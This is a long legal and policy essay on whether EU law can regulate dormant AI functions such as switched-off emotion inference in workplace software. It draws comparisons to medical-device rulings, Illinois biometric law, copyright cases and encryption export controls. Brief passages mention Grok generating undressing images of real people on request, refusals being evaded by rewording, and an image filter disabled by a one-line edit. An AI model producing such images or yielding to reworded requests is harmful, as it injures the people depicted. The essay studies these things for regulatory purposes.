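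Article 25 matters more for the version of the software that only transcribes calls. Turning on emotion analysis of customers would change the software's purpose and make it high-risk. The call centre would then become the provider, responsible for the technical documentation and for showing that the system complied with the Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that an organisation can acquire these duties without developing anything, for example by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk task.

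The original supplier would normally have to give the call centre the information it needed to comply. But the supplier would be free of this duty if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier can therefore gain legally by declaring a function off-limits while leaving it in the product. The call centre would be responsible for a model that it did not build and might not be able to examine.

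### When an update switches it on

Suppose an update from the supplier turns on staff analysis without anyone in Lisbon changing the setting. The supplier might do this deliberately, or by mistake, as when Knight Capital's staff revived Power Peg.

A supplier that deliberately turned the function on could hardly rely on terms that forbid its use. The case is harder if the supplier turned it on by mistake. If only intended purpose counts, the supplier still does not intend the software to analyse staff, because the instructions and sales material have not changed. The European Commission's test gives a more sensible result, since it also covers systems that are reasonably likely to "behave" in a prohibited way. The Commission also expects providers to keep monitoring and updating their systems after the sale so that they do not lead to a prohibited practice.

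One difficulty is that "placing on the market" means supplying a system for the first time, and the call centre already had the software. But EU product law generally treats a product as new after a substantial change, so the supplier could be placing a new system on the market. A substantial change would also require a new assessment under the high-risk rules. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that EU officials were still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how suppliers and customers divide responsibility.

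An update can also bring an older product under the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's draft, systems on the market before a cutoff date are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption has never applied to the ban, so a supplier cannot defend prohibited emotion inference by pointing to the product's age.

It is uncertain whether the call centre breaks the ban before it knows about the update. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention knowledge or intention in connection with use. But the European Commission describes a deployer as someone who takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, and the call centre never decided to analyse its staff. An authority setting a fine would have to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. Once the call centre discovered the function, it would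 have to stop using it.

### Data protection law and the duty to switch functions off

The AI Act leaves data protection law in force. Article 25 of the GDPR requires a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, to ensure that by default it processes only the data it needs for each purpose. In the example, the controller is the call centre.

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In its Guidelines 4/2019, the Board tells controllers who use other companies' software to switch off functions that have no legal basis or do not fit the intended purpose. Under its Guidelines 3/2019, on video cameras, controllers should also choose equipment without unnecessary functions, such as audio recording, and must deactivate any that the equipment does have.

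The Board addresses dormant capabilities more directly than the Commission does, but it makes the buyer responsible for them. Article 25 of the GDPR does not bind a manufacturer that processes no personal data itself. If the supplier shipped staff analysis switched on, the call centre would have to find the setting and turn it off. Discarding the results would not be enough, because producing them already counts as processing. Once the analysis was off, the GDPR would not normally require anyone to remove the capability.

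The Hungarian data protection authority applied the GDPR to similar software in its 2022 decision against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer service calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that analysing both customers and employees this way broke several of the GDPR's main principles, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also fined the bank 250 million forints. The authority said the bank needed to weigh its interests against its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable.

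The decision suggests that the part of the Lisbon software that analyses customers may be legally risky. The AI Act's ban does not cover the analysis of customers, but the Hungarian authority objected to it under the GDPR. The authority treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data, without classifying them as biometric. A company that escaped the AI Act's ban because its software could not identify anyone could therefore still break the GDPR.

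The EU's directive on platform work gives stronger protection to people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. It prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring to process personal data about these workers' emotional or psychological state. The rule is not limited to biometric data, so it also covers moods inferred from text messages. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. They may also adopt rules for other workers that are stricter than the AI Act, and the European Commission gives a ban on medical uses of emotion recognition at work as an example.

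### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the AI Act's ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. If the Lisbon call centre were one of these, with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be €1.4 million. For breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties, the limits are €15 million or 3 percent.

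National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act may complain, but workers can hardly complain about a function they cannot detect.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. In early 2026, about a year after the Article 5 bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of them. The Budapest Bank decision therefore remained the better guide to how a regulator might treat emotion inference at work, although it was made under an older law and concerned a function that was running.

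## Can the law regulate what a product can do, not only what it is for?

The law can regulate what a product can do, but it seldom does so on that basis alone. Most product laws depend on what the maker intends a product for, and most privacy laws apply only once someone collects or uses data. A switched-off emotion function that its maker has declared off-limits has no official purpose and collects no data, so it can fall outside both. A law based on capability could cover it from the day of sale.

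Some laws already regulate what a product can do. Germany banned a talking doll in 2017 because strangers could listen through it. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that can readily produce sexual images of real people and lack adequate safeguards, even if their makers never meant them to do so. This ban is the closest EU law comes to a rule about dormant capabilities, though it does not cover emotion inference.

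### Purpose: brain recordings and prescriptions

European courts have dealt for years with products that could do medical work but were sold for something else. A medical device needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. The directive behind the two leading rulings covered equipment and software "intended by the manufacturer" for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, as Mondaq's *Court of Justice clarifies meaning of medical device* explains.

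*Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012) concerned ActiveTwo, a Dutch system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) reports that researchers used it to study cognition and that BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. Brain Products, a German competitor, argued that BioSemi needed a CE mark anyway, because one part of the definition of a medical device covered equipment for investigating a physiological process and did not mention medicine. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It did not matter that a hospital might have used ActiveTwo to record the same signals.

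A test based on capability would have covered a very wide range of products. A comment in Hospital Pharmacy Europe pointed out that a more literal reading could have turned toothbrushes and false nails into medical devices. The advocate general, who advises the judges before they rule, thought such a test would have made research equipment impossible to sell. But according to William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*, he considered a product that by its nature serves only medical purposes to be a medical device whatever its maker calls it. A function that can only rate the mood of staff would be in a similar position, because its supplier could hardly claim it had another purpose.

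*Snitem* (2017) was about a Philips program that helped intensive care doctors prescribe by using a patient's data to detect unsuitable drugs, harmful combinations and excessive doses. Taylor Wessing (2018) explains that the court set two conditions for software to count as a medical device, one about its objective and one about the resulting action, and that use in a medical setting was not enough to meet them. The prescription function qualified even though software does not act directly on the body.

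The court also classified the software function by function. If a program has several modules, only those that meet the definition need a CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify the boundaries between the modules. The same approach to emotion inference would stop a supplier from hiding an emotion module behind a product's main task, such as transcribing calls. A regulator could assess the module by itself, but would still have to show that the supplier intended it for the prohibited purpose.

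In July 2026 the court gave capability a larger role. The case, *Diagramm Halbach*, concerned blank wristbands for identifying hospital patients, which their manufacturer had advertised with statistics on medication errors. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that a medical device must have a medical purpose, shown by what the manufacturer tells people about its use, and must be objectively able to serve such a purpose. The wristbands met neither condition. The law firm Sidley thinks the judgment will help classify borderline software and AI tools, although Osborne Clarke notes that it left open how to treat software with several modules.

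The capability requirement therefore narrows the scope of medical-device law. A manufacturer cannot make a wristband a medical device just by advertising it as one, but equipment that could do medical work still falls outside the law if the manufacturer genuinely sells it for something else. A working emotion function that its supplier tells customers not to use would meet the capability requirement but not the purpose requirement.

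### Capability: My Friend Cayla

My Friend Cayla was a doll that answered children's questions. It picked up the child's voice with a microphone and passed it by Bluetooth to a phone, which sent it over the internet. The Bluetooth connection needed no password, so a stranger nearby could listen or speak through the doll. In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency, banned Cayla as a concealed listening device.

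The agency relied on a section of the Telecommunications Act that prohibited making, selling or owning certain transmitters disguised as everyday objects, so it did not have to prove that anyone had spied on a child. Because the section covered ownership, the agency told parents to destroy the doll, although it said it did not plan to take action against them.

Few governments have acted so directly against something a product could do but might never have done. But the section covered only disguised objects that were both particularly suited to secret listening and intended for it, so capability alone was not enough. Nobody sold Cayla as a listening device, so the agency must have inferred the intention from how the doll worked.

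The German law was narrow because it covered only disguised devices. A phone can record a conversation as well as Cayla could, but it fell outside the law because everyone knows that a phone has a microphone. An office camera with a dormant emotion function would probably fall outside it too, since it looks like a camera and only its software is hidden.

Patent law offers another way to limit a capability test. In January 2026 the Munich division of the Unified Patent Court confirmed that a device can infringe a patent even if people normally operate it differently, as long as the infringing use remains possible. Tuffreau reports in *For medical devices possible use amounts to infringement only if the use* that, for medical devices, the court also required the use to be in line with medical practice. The court dismissed the claim. A similar limit on a capability test for emotion inference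 would disregard technically possible uses that no employer would realistically attempt.

### Conduct: the Illinois biometric privacy act

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies based on what a company does with people's data. Before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for at least $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a theme park that took a boy's thumbprint for a season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation itself.

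The act is effective against functions that run unannounced. An app that scanned workers' faces without telling them could violate it even if the app discarded the results, because the collection itself is the violation. A worker would not have to show that the software was accurate or that a manager had acted on its output. But the act does not apply while the function is off, because the app is not collecting anything.

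It also tends not to cover suppliers whose software runs on other people's equipment. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple neither possessed nor collected the fingerprints and face data that iPhones use for unlocking, because the data stayed on the phones, under the owners' control. The supplier of an emotion model that runs entirely on an employer's computers could make a similar argument. If it succeeded, only the employer would be responsible.

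The model might fall outside the Illinois act if it cannot identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the act does not cover face data that cannot identify a person. A court could open the same gap in the EU's workplace ban by reading the GDPR's definition of biometric data into it.

A law about conduct can nevertheless change what companies sell. Sony does not offer its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog recognises faces. Google sells its Nest cameras there but withholds the feature that recognises familiar visitors. Withholding a feature is cheaper for most makers, so a law against collecting data can create dormant capabilities, such as face recognition that is off only because of where the customer lives.

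### Tools with lawful and unlawful uses

Film studios sued Sony under American copyright law because its Betamax recorder let people copy television programmes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringements if the equipment is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

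This test protects the seller if the product is capable of even one substantial lawful use, however many unlawful uses it has. It would protect almost any supplier of emotion inference, because researchers can use the same function lawfully, and companies that analyse their customers often can too.

The court limited this protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), about file-sharing programs that people used mostly to copy music and films. It held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for copying, and earned more from advertising as use grew. They had also not tried to filter out copyrighted files. But the court added that a missing filter could not by itself prove unlawful intent if the tool had substantial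 lawful uses.

Under *Grokster*, a call-centre supplier would risk liability if it told employers how useful staff analysis could be, but probably not if it shipped the same function without mentioning it. Under the EU's new bans, however, a missing safeguard can make a sale illegal even without evidence that the seller wanted misuse.

### The EU's 2026 test for sexual images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to undress women and some children in photographs. Grok produced the images and posted them publicly. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked such edits of real people. Because xAI offered Grok as a general assistant, a ban based on a product's intended purpose might not have covered it.

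The European Union responded in Regulation 2026/1744, which added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Many general image generators can produce such material if nothing stops them, so a new paragraph, Article 5(1a), limits the bans. A provider may not market a system or put it into service if

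- producing the material is the system's intended purpose, or
- producing it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The first condition is an ordinary purpose test, which covers an app sold for undressing people. The second concerns capability, and requires a regulator to assess whether the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions make the outcome foreseeable. After the Grok episode, the maker of a photo editor that accepts written instructions could hardly claim that the outcome was unforeseeable. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again.

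The wording about modification separates a user who types a clever request from one who retrains the model, but it leaves many cases in between unclear. The first public release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers, came with a filter for sexual images that users could disable by editing a line of code. That edit is a technical modification, but few people would call it significant.

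A seller's liability depends partly on what its system can do, but under Article 5(1a) a user's liability depends on what they are trying to do. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A designer who draws landscapes with an unsafe generator does not break them, and neither does someone who gets a prohibited image by accident.

### Which safeguards are enough?

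Recital 12 of the regulation lists measures that could count. Some change the model, such as cleaning the training data or training it to refuse requests. Others operate outside it, such as filters on requests and outputs, detection of abuse, restrictions on use, and a way for people to report misuse. A provider that keeps control of its system, for example by running it on a website, may also have to track misuse.

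The safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably stop the system from producing the material, or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it will. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough by itself. Suppliers of emotion inference face a lighter requirement, because the Commission accepts that they may be able to provide little more than clear terms and instructions.

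How reliable a safeguard must be is uncertain. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the outcome, while the recital also accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. These can be very different in practice. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that a user gets at least one prohibited image in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

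or about 63 percent after 100 attempts. A filter that stops 99.9 percent would bring this down to about 10 percent. The regulation does not give a figure, and the state of the art will keep moving. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Open-source releases are harder still, because their makers cannot see what users do or repair copies already downloaded. Recital 12 allows for this in correcting misuse, because the correction has to be reasonable for the system, including how the provider released it. Prevention has no similarly explicit allowance, only the general rule that measures should be reasonable for the specific system.

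Henrik Alexandersson, a Swedish writer on digital rights, thinks that a developer who adapts an open model to undress people is the provider of a banned system (*EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, 2026). He finds it less clear that the ban covers someone who only distributes a general model's weights. The bans apply to AI systems, and a file of weights is arguably just a component of one.

Campaigners disagree about how far the law should reach. Before the regulation passed, AlgorithmWatch warned in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that a ban could restrict open-source AI too much, and proposed exempting systems with adequate safeguards. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. In *Targeted and Ignored*, they found that one in six women in the European Parliament were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with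 it online, for example on pages that linked their portraits to undressing apps.

EU law is moving toward regulating a technology's ability to create content as well as the spread of that content. Alexandersson considers this change most remarkable but slightly overstates how far it goes. Under recital 12, the prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A company may build a model that could make prohibited pictures, and may sell a product based on it, if the product has adequate safeguards.

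The first days of the bans gave little evidence of whether the capability test works. On the day they took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. But these sites exist to undress people, so regulators can act against them under the simpler purpose test alone. A case against a general image generator with weak filters would be a better trial of the capability test.

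### The same test applied to emotion inference

Article 5(1a) applies only to the two new bans, not to the ban on emotion inference at work in Article 5(1)(f). If it also covered that ban, a provider would break the law when inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, without a medical or safety reason, was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of its system and the system lacked adequate safeguards.

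DeepFace, a free face-analysis library, returns emotion labels by default, so the outcome is reproducible and needs no modification. It is also foreseeable that some employer will use the library on its staff, since it is free. The developer could turn the emotion function off by default, but users could turn it on again by adding one word to a request. Since the library runs on other people's machines, the developer cannot tell whether a face belongs to a worker, a customer or a volunteer in an experiment.

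The surest way to comply would be to move the emotion model into a separate package, which is technically easy because the model is already a separate file. But that package would have to meet the same test, and its developer would know no more about its users. If a regulator insisted on reliable prevention, the developer might have to stop distributing the function altogether, even to researchers. The developer might only add a warning to the documentation if the regulator accepted whatever is reasonable for a free library.

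An app built on the library would be easier to judge. The maker of an app that estimates customers' ages could leave out the emotion model. Somebody would then have to rebuild the app to get emotion labels, which is much closer to a significant modification than changing a setting is.

In the Lisbon call-centre example, misuse of the switched-off staff analysis function is foreseeable because the function analyses only staff. The misuse is reproducible because the function is finished and a manager can turn it on just by changing a setting.

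The result would therefore depend on how the capability was locked. If users could switch it on in an ordinary menu, selling the product would probably be illegal. If they needed a key that the supplier withheld, the supplier would have a good defence, depending on how hard the key was to get around. At present the supplier can argue that it never intended anyone to analyse staff, but under the borrowed test that argument would not be enough.

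An employer could play a recording of a worker to a general-purpose voice model and ask whether the worker sounds annoyed. The model would probably answer, and the answer need not be correct to count as an inference. If the model refused, the employer could reword the question, so the provider would have to train the model to refuse reworded versions too.

But the provider would have trouble deciding what the model should refuse, because a recording may not reveal whether the speaker is a customer or an employee. An image filter can at least check whether a picture shows a naked body. Image generators have a similar problem, since, as Alexandersson observes, a tool can hardly determine whether somebody has consented. Their makers can solve it by refusing to undress any real person, which takes little away from other users. A voice model that never commented on tone, however, would be less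 useful to language learners, actors and people who find tone hard to interpret.

### What wider coverage would gain and cost

The main gain would be timing. The table compares how each approach, if applied to emotion inference at work, would treat the Lisbon supplier.

| Legal test | Could it reach the supplier before activation? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose, as in *Brain Products* | Probably not | The supplier's instructions and sales material |
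| Disguised capability, as with Cayla | No | Whether the equipment looks like something else |
| Conduct, as in Illinois | No | Whether anyone has collected a voiceprint |
| Promotion of misuse, as in *Grokster* | No | Active encouragement, followed by actual misuse |
| Capability without safeguards, as in Article 5(1a) | Yes | How easily a customer can turn the function on |

Regulating the supplier early matters most when workers cannot detect misuse, because a rule about conduct can be enforced only if someone discovers the violation. Under a safeguards test, a regulator could examine the product before it harmed anyone. Suppliers would also no longer benefit from declaring a function off-limits while leaving it in the menu.

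Regulating what a product can do creates uncertainty for suppliers. A supplier usually knows what it intends a product for, but it has much more trouble predicting whether a regulator will consider a lock adequate or a modification significant. The maximum fines are very large, the same as for emotion inference at work. As Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, small and medium-sized firms again have a lower limit, but companies just above that size do not. Such a company has good reason to block more than the law requires, a risk that Alexandersson also sees in the image ban.

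Blocking too much is acceptable when few lawful uses would be lost. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make a realistic nude picture of a real person without their consent. But emotion inference is prohibited only in certain places, and the same function can be lawful when applied to the person on the other end of a phone call. This difference is the best argument against copying Article 5(1a) into the workplace ban unchanged.

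A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit by applying the safeguards test only to finished emotion functions in products sold for managing or monitoring staff, such as call-centre software and workplace cameras. Suppliers of those products know who their customers are, and they can remove a function or control who can unlock it. General models and free libraries would stay under the existing rules, which make the employer answerable for using them on staff. Some employers would then build their own systems from those models and libraries, but that would take work, and they could not claim that the function came with the software.

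## What does the history of controls on dual-use software show?

Under export control law, the status of unused encryption in a product already depends on how the maker has locked it. Officials who restrict exports of strong encryption had to decide whether a product contains it if the customer needs a key from the maker to use it. Their answer is more precise than anything in the AI Act, although they were concerned with foreign armies and spies rather than office workers.

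Dual-use items are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, part of a review of the EU's rules, also mentions their use in human rights violations. About forty countries agree on lists of these items through the Wassenaar Arrangement and write the lists into their own laws. A company needs authorisation to export a listed item from the EU. The lists mostly describe items by technical properties, such as the length of an encryption key, so an exporter can check a product before it has a buyer.

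The control lists change slowly. The latest EU update adopts decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups made in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that the update took effect on 20 November 2026 and added certain software libraries under information security. The EU's previous update included controls that the groups had failed to adopt unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025).

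### Short keys in exported browsers

In November 1996 the US government moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List, which covers weapons, to the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items. Exporters still faced strict limits, and most exported web browsers used secret keys of only 40 bits.

Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can try to read it by testing every possible key. A 40-bit key is a row of 40 zeros and ones, so the number of possible keys is

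2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. Browsers for the American market used 128-bit keys. There are 2⁸⁸ times as many of these, a number that begins with a 3 and has 26 more digits.

A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which was not many even in 1997. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997) describes a public contest early that year in which Ian Goldberg, at the University of California, Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. At the same speed, a search for a 128-bit key would take about 10²³ years.

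Netscape's exported browsers contained the strong cipher (the procedure that scrambles the message) but restricted how the browser chose its keys. McKay explains that Netscape's encryption routines had no built-in limit on key length. The export version kept 40 bits of the key secret and, where the cipher needed a longer key, filled the rest with material that it sent unencrypted. A web server could therefore report a 128-bit key of which only 40 bits were secret.

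Version 4 of Netscape's Communicator software came even closer to a dormant capability. In a notice copied into a cryptography mailing list message, *Re: Fortify* (1998), Netscape told foreign customers that strong encryption was "built into all Netscape Communicator client products", but that they could use it only with particular servers approved for export. Americans and Canadians who declared that they were eligible could download a version in which strong encryption was always on.

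VeriSign, a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, decided which servers to approve. Outside the United States, only certified banks could apply. In October 1997, McKay knew of no announcement that VeriSign had approved any of them. People all over the world may therefore have had strong encryption on their computers that no foreign server could activate.

McKay's free program, Fortify, removed the restriction. Anyone who ran it on an exported copy of Netscape got a browser that used 128-bit keys with every server that supported them, approved or not. McKay wrote that Fortify added no new functions and did not change the ciphers. Users could reverse the change. By March 1998, Fortify was also available for IBM's OS/2 operating system (McKay, 1998, *Fortify for Netscape on OS/2*).

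American law could stop Netscape from exporting a browser with strong encryption switched on. But Netscape exported the cipher with a restriction around it, and a programmer in Australia could then remove the restriction without getting any more encryption code from the United States. The restriction was weak because it was part of a program on the user's own computer. A supplier has a similar problem if it installs a complete emotion-recognition model at an employer's office and relies on a local setting to keep it off.

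### Empty slots and the rules of 2000

A company could ship software without encryption but with a ready-made place for customers to plug in a cipher from elsewhere. Engineers called this "crypto with a hole". American officials controlled these products too, because otherwise a company could have exported everything except the cipher and let a foreign supplier provide it.

US rules define an *open cryptographic interface* as a mechanism that lets a customer insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. Microsoft kept the encryption slot in Windows from meeting this definition by making the system accept only modules that Microsoft had digitally signed. A foreign company could write a module, but Windows would not run it without Microsoft's signature.

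Rules about slots for add-on software can easily cover too much. Almost every computer lets its owner add software, including encryption software, so the American definition excludes general interfaces that accept any kind of add-on and contain no encryption themselves. A rule about slots for emotion-inference software would need a similar exception, or it would cover every laptop with a camera. Even with that exception, the rule might cover an office camera with a special connection for mood-analysis software, although such a camera has no dormant capability as sold.

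In January 2000 the US Commerce Department relaxed the rules enough for companies to sell strong encryption to most of the world. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reports that Netscape responded by offering 128-bit browsers worldwide in 23 languages. The limit had already risen once. SillyDog's user guide, *Which encryption level of Netscape browser do I have?*, lists international versions with 40-bit keys up to version 4.51, then 56-bit keys. It lists 128-bit keys in every copy from version 4.72, which meant ordinary users no longer needed Fortify.

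### When a switched-off function counts

Governments still control some exports of encryption, and they have a rule for products that ship with it turned off. The rule is in entry 5A002 of the Wassenaar list, which includes equipment that keeps data confidential using symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of these controls, explains the rule in *Cryptographic Activation*. Encryption counts if it is usable, has been activated, or can be activated without a secure mechanism. The entry does not cover a product if customers still need a licence key to turn the encryption on, provided the mechanism is secure.

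The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) defines "cryptographic activation" as any technique that specifically enables an item's encryption through a mechanism the manufacturer implements. The mechanism must be unique to one copy of the item, or to one customer who has several copies. Digitally signed certificates and licence keys based on serial numbers can both qualify.

Suppose a company makes office routers and ships them with strong encryption turned off. To keep the routers outside the entry, the company must lock the encryption with a technical mechanism. A customer's contractual promise not to use it is not enough. Each key must work for only one router or one customer. A master code for every router would not qualify, even if the company kept it secret, because a single leak would allow all of them to be unlocked.

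The company may also have to show that no one can use a product's encryption without secure activation, because national authorities can demand details of the product to check this. When the company later sells a customer the activation key, it has to check the key against the control list too, since the list has separate entries for activation tokens. The company can then ship the same router everywhere and concentrate its export checks on the keys.

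The definition does not specify how strong a lock has to be. A digital signature that the router checks against a key stored in tamper-resistant hardware is much harder to defeat than a serial number typed into a menu, but both might involve a licence key. So officials have to judge whether a particular mechanism is secure, much as regulators have to judge whether safeguards are adequate under the EU's 2026 ban on systems that make sexual images of real people.

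BIS says the exemption was in a separate note until a 2016 rule moved it into the main entry, and that the move did not change which products were exempted. AEB's summary of the November 2026 update mentions no change to the exemption.

The table applies the rule to products from earlier in this account, as if emotion inference or face recognition were encryption.

| Product | What turns the function on | Would the function count? |
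|---|---|---|
| Exported Netscape Communicator | An approved server, or Fortify | Yes, because approval was not unique to one copy or customer |
| Amazon Rekognition | One word in the customer's request | Yes |
| Meta's app with NameTag | Names and faces from Meta, or a researcher with a copy of the app | Yes |
| Lisbon call-centre software with an ordinary menu | A manager's choice | Yes |
| The same software with a separate key for each customer | A key from the supplier | No, if the mechanism is secure |
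| General-purpose voice model | A typed sentence | Yes, unless something reliably blocks the request |

Under this encryption rule, a function counts unless the maker has locked it properly, whatever the maker's stated purpose. By contrast, the EU's ban on emotion inference at work may let a supplier sell a finished function because the instructions forbid its use. The encryption rule is also clearer for suppliers than a general duty to provide safeguards, since it specifies who must build the lock and how many customers one key may serve.

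Locking individual features is least suited to general-purpose models. A router maker can lock its encryption because it knows which code does the encrypting. A model's skill at judging tone of voice isn't stored in its own file that developers could lock, and whether they can reliably block such a skill is a separate technical question.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Because web servers had to communicate with browsers exported under the 1990s rules, programmers added deliberately weak options, known as export-grade encryption, to the standard for secure web connections. Hardly anyone needed these options after 2000, but many servers continued to accept them.

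In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a server could make both use an export-grade key, break it, and then read or alter the traffic. Bugs in several major browsers made this possible without users ever choosing weak encryption. Threatpost (2016) put the cost of breaking a server's key at about $100.

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced a similar attack, Logjam, that May. It exploited a flaw in the standard itself and affected all modern browsers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), a later magazine version of their paper, explains that export-grade options limited one of the numbers used to set up a connection to 512 bits. After a week of calculations for each of the two most common of these numbers, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Among the vulnerable popular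 sites, 82 percent used the same number, because it came with many versions of Apache, a widely used web server program.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to measure how many servers were vulnerable to FREAK. The table compares their figures for 3 March with those for Logjam.

| Servers using HTTPS, early 2015 | Open to FREAK | Open to Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
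| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All servers | 26.3% | Not given |

Logjam also affected 14.8 percent of servers using one common method of protecting email in transit.

Even specialists had not expected so many servers to still support export-grade encryption. David Adrian, who worked on both projects, told Threatpost that the team had thought nobody did. Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), a cryptographer's blog post, first gave the share of servers open to FREAK as 5.2 percent and then, after a correction, as 36.7 percent.

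The share of servers offering export options fell quickly once people knew of the danger. Durumeric and colleagues later recorded 6.5 percent among servers with trusted certificates, but the share among the most popular domains had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. They advised server operators to disable the export options immediately and warned that the options were dangerous even on servers whose other software was up to date.

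FREAK and Logjam are good evidence of how long unused code can last, although neither involved unlocking a forbidden function. The forgotten options existed because of the controls, and they made products weaker. Fifteen years after the rules changed, more than a third of trusted servers still accepted an option that almost nobody wanted. Removing it would have taken each operator a little work and brought no visible benefit, so many left it alone. A supplier with a switched-off emotion function is in much the same position, as Knight Capital was with its old Power Peg code.

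A law on dormant functions could also leave obsolete modes in products. If suppliers respond to a European rule by building a separate European mode, they will have to maintain, test and eventually remove it. If they leave the dormant function out of the product instead, there is no extra mode that they might forget to remove.

### Intrusion software

Governments later extended export controls to surveillance tools. They added equipment for intercepting phone traffic in 2012, after Libya's government used interception tools on its people. In December 2013, the Wassenaar members added controls related to *intrusion software*, the kind of program police and spy agencies plant on a target's phone or computer.

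The definition is based on what the software does. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or make the device run instructions from outside. Strictly, the controls apply less to the planted program than to the systems around it, such as those that generate, deliver or command it.

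Security researchers objected, especially after the US government published a draft of its own version in 2015. To find and repair a flaw, a researcher may have to write code that exploits it and send that code to a colleague or the software's maker in another country. Such code can do the same things as a spy's code. The researchers feared that they would need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product, while attackers would ignore the requirement.

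In 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents from the controls, and narrowed the wording on command and control. The definition of intrusion software also excludes legitimate programs such as debuggers and software that owners install to track or recover their devices.

Defenders and attackers were using the same techniques, so a definition based on capability needed exceptions based on purpose. Rules on emotion inference would probably need them too. To measure whether a product's emotion function misreads Black workers' faces, a researcher or a regulator's technician has to run that function on faces. A rule that treated every activation as misuse would make it harder to find out what products can do.

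### Emotion recognition in EU export law

Regulation 2021/821, the EU's current law on dual-use exports, can cover surveillance tools that are not on any list. Article 5 applies to *cyber-surveillance items*, which are dual-use items specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs authorisation if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter knows of such an intention, it must notify the authorities.

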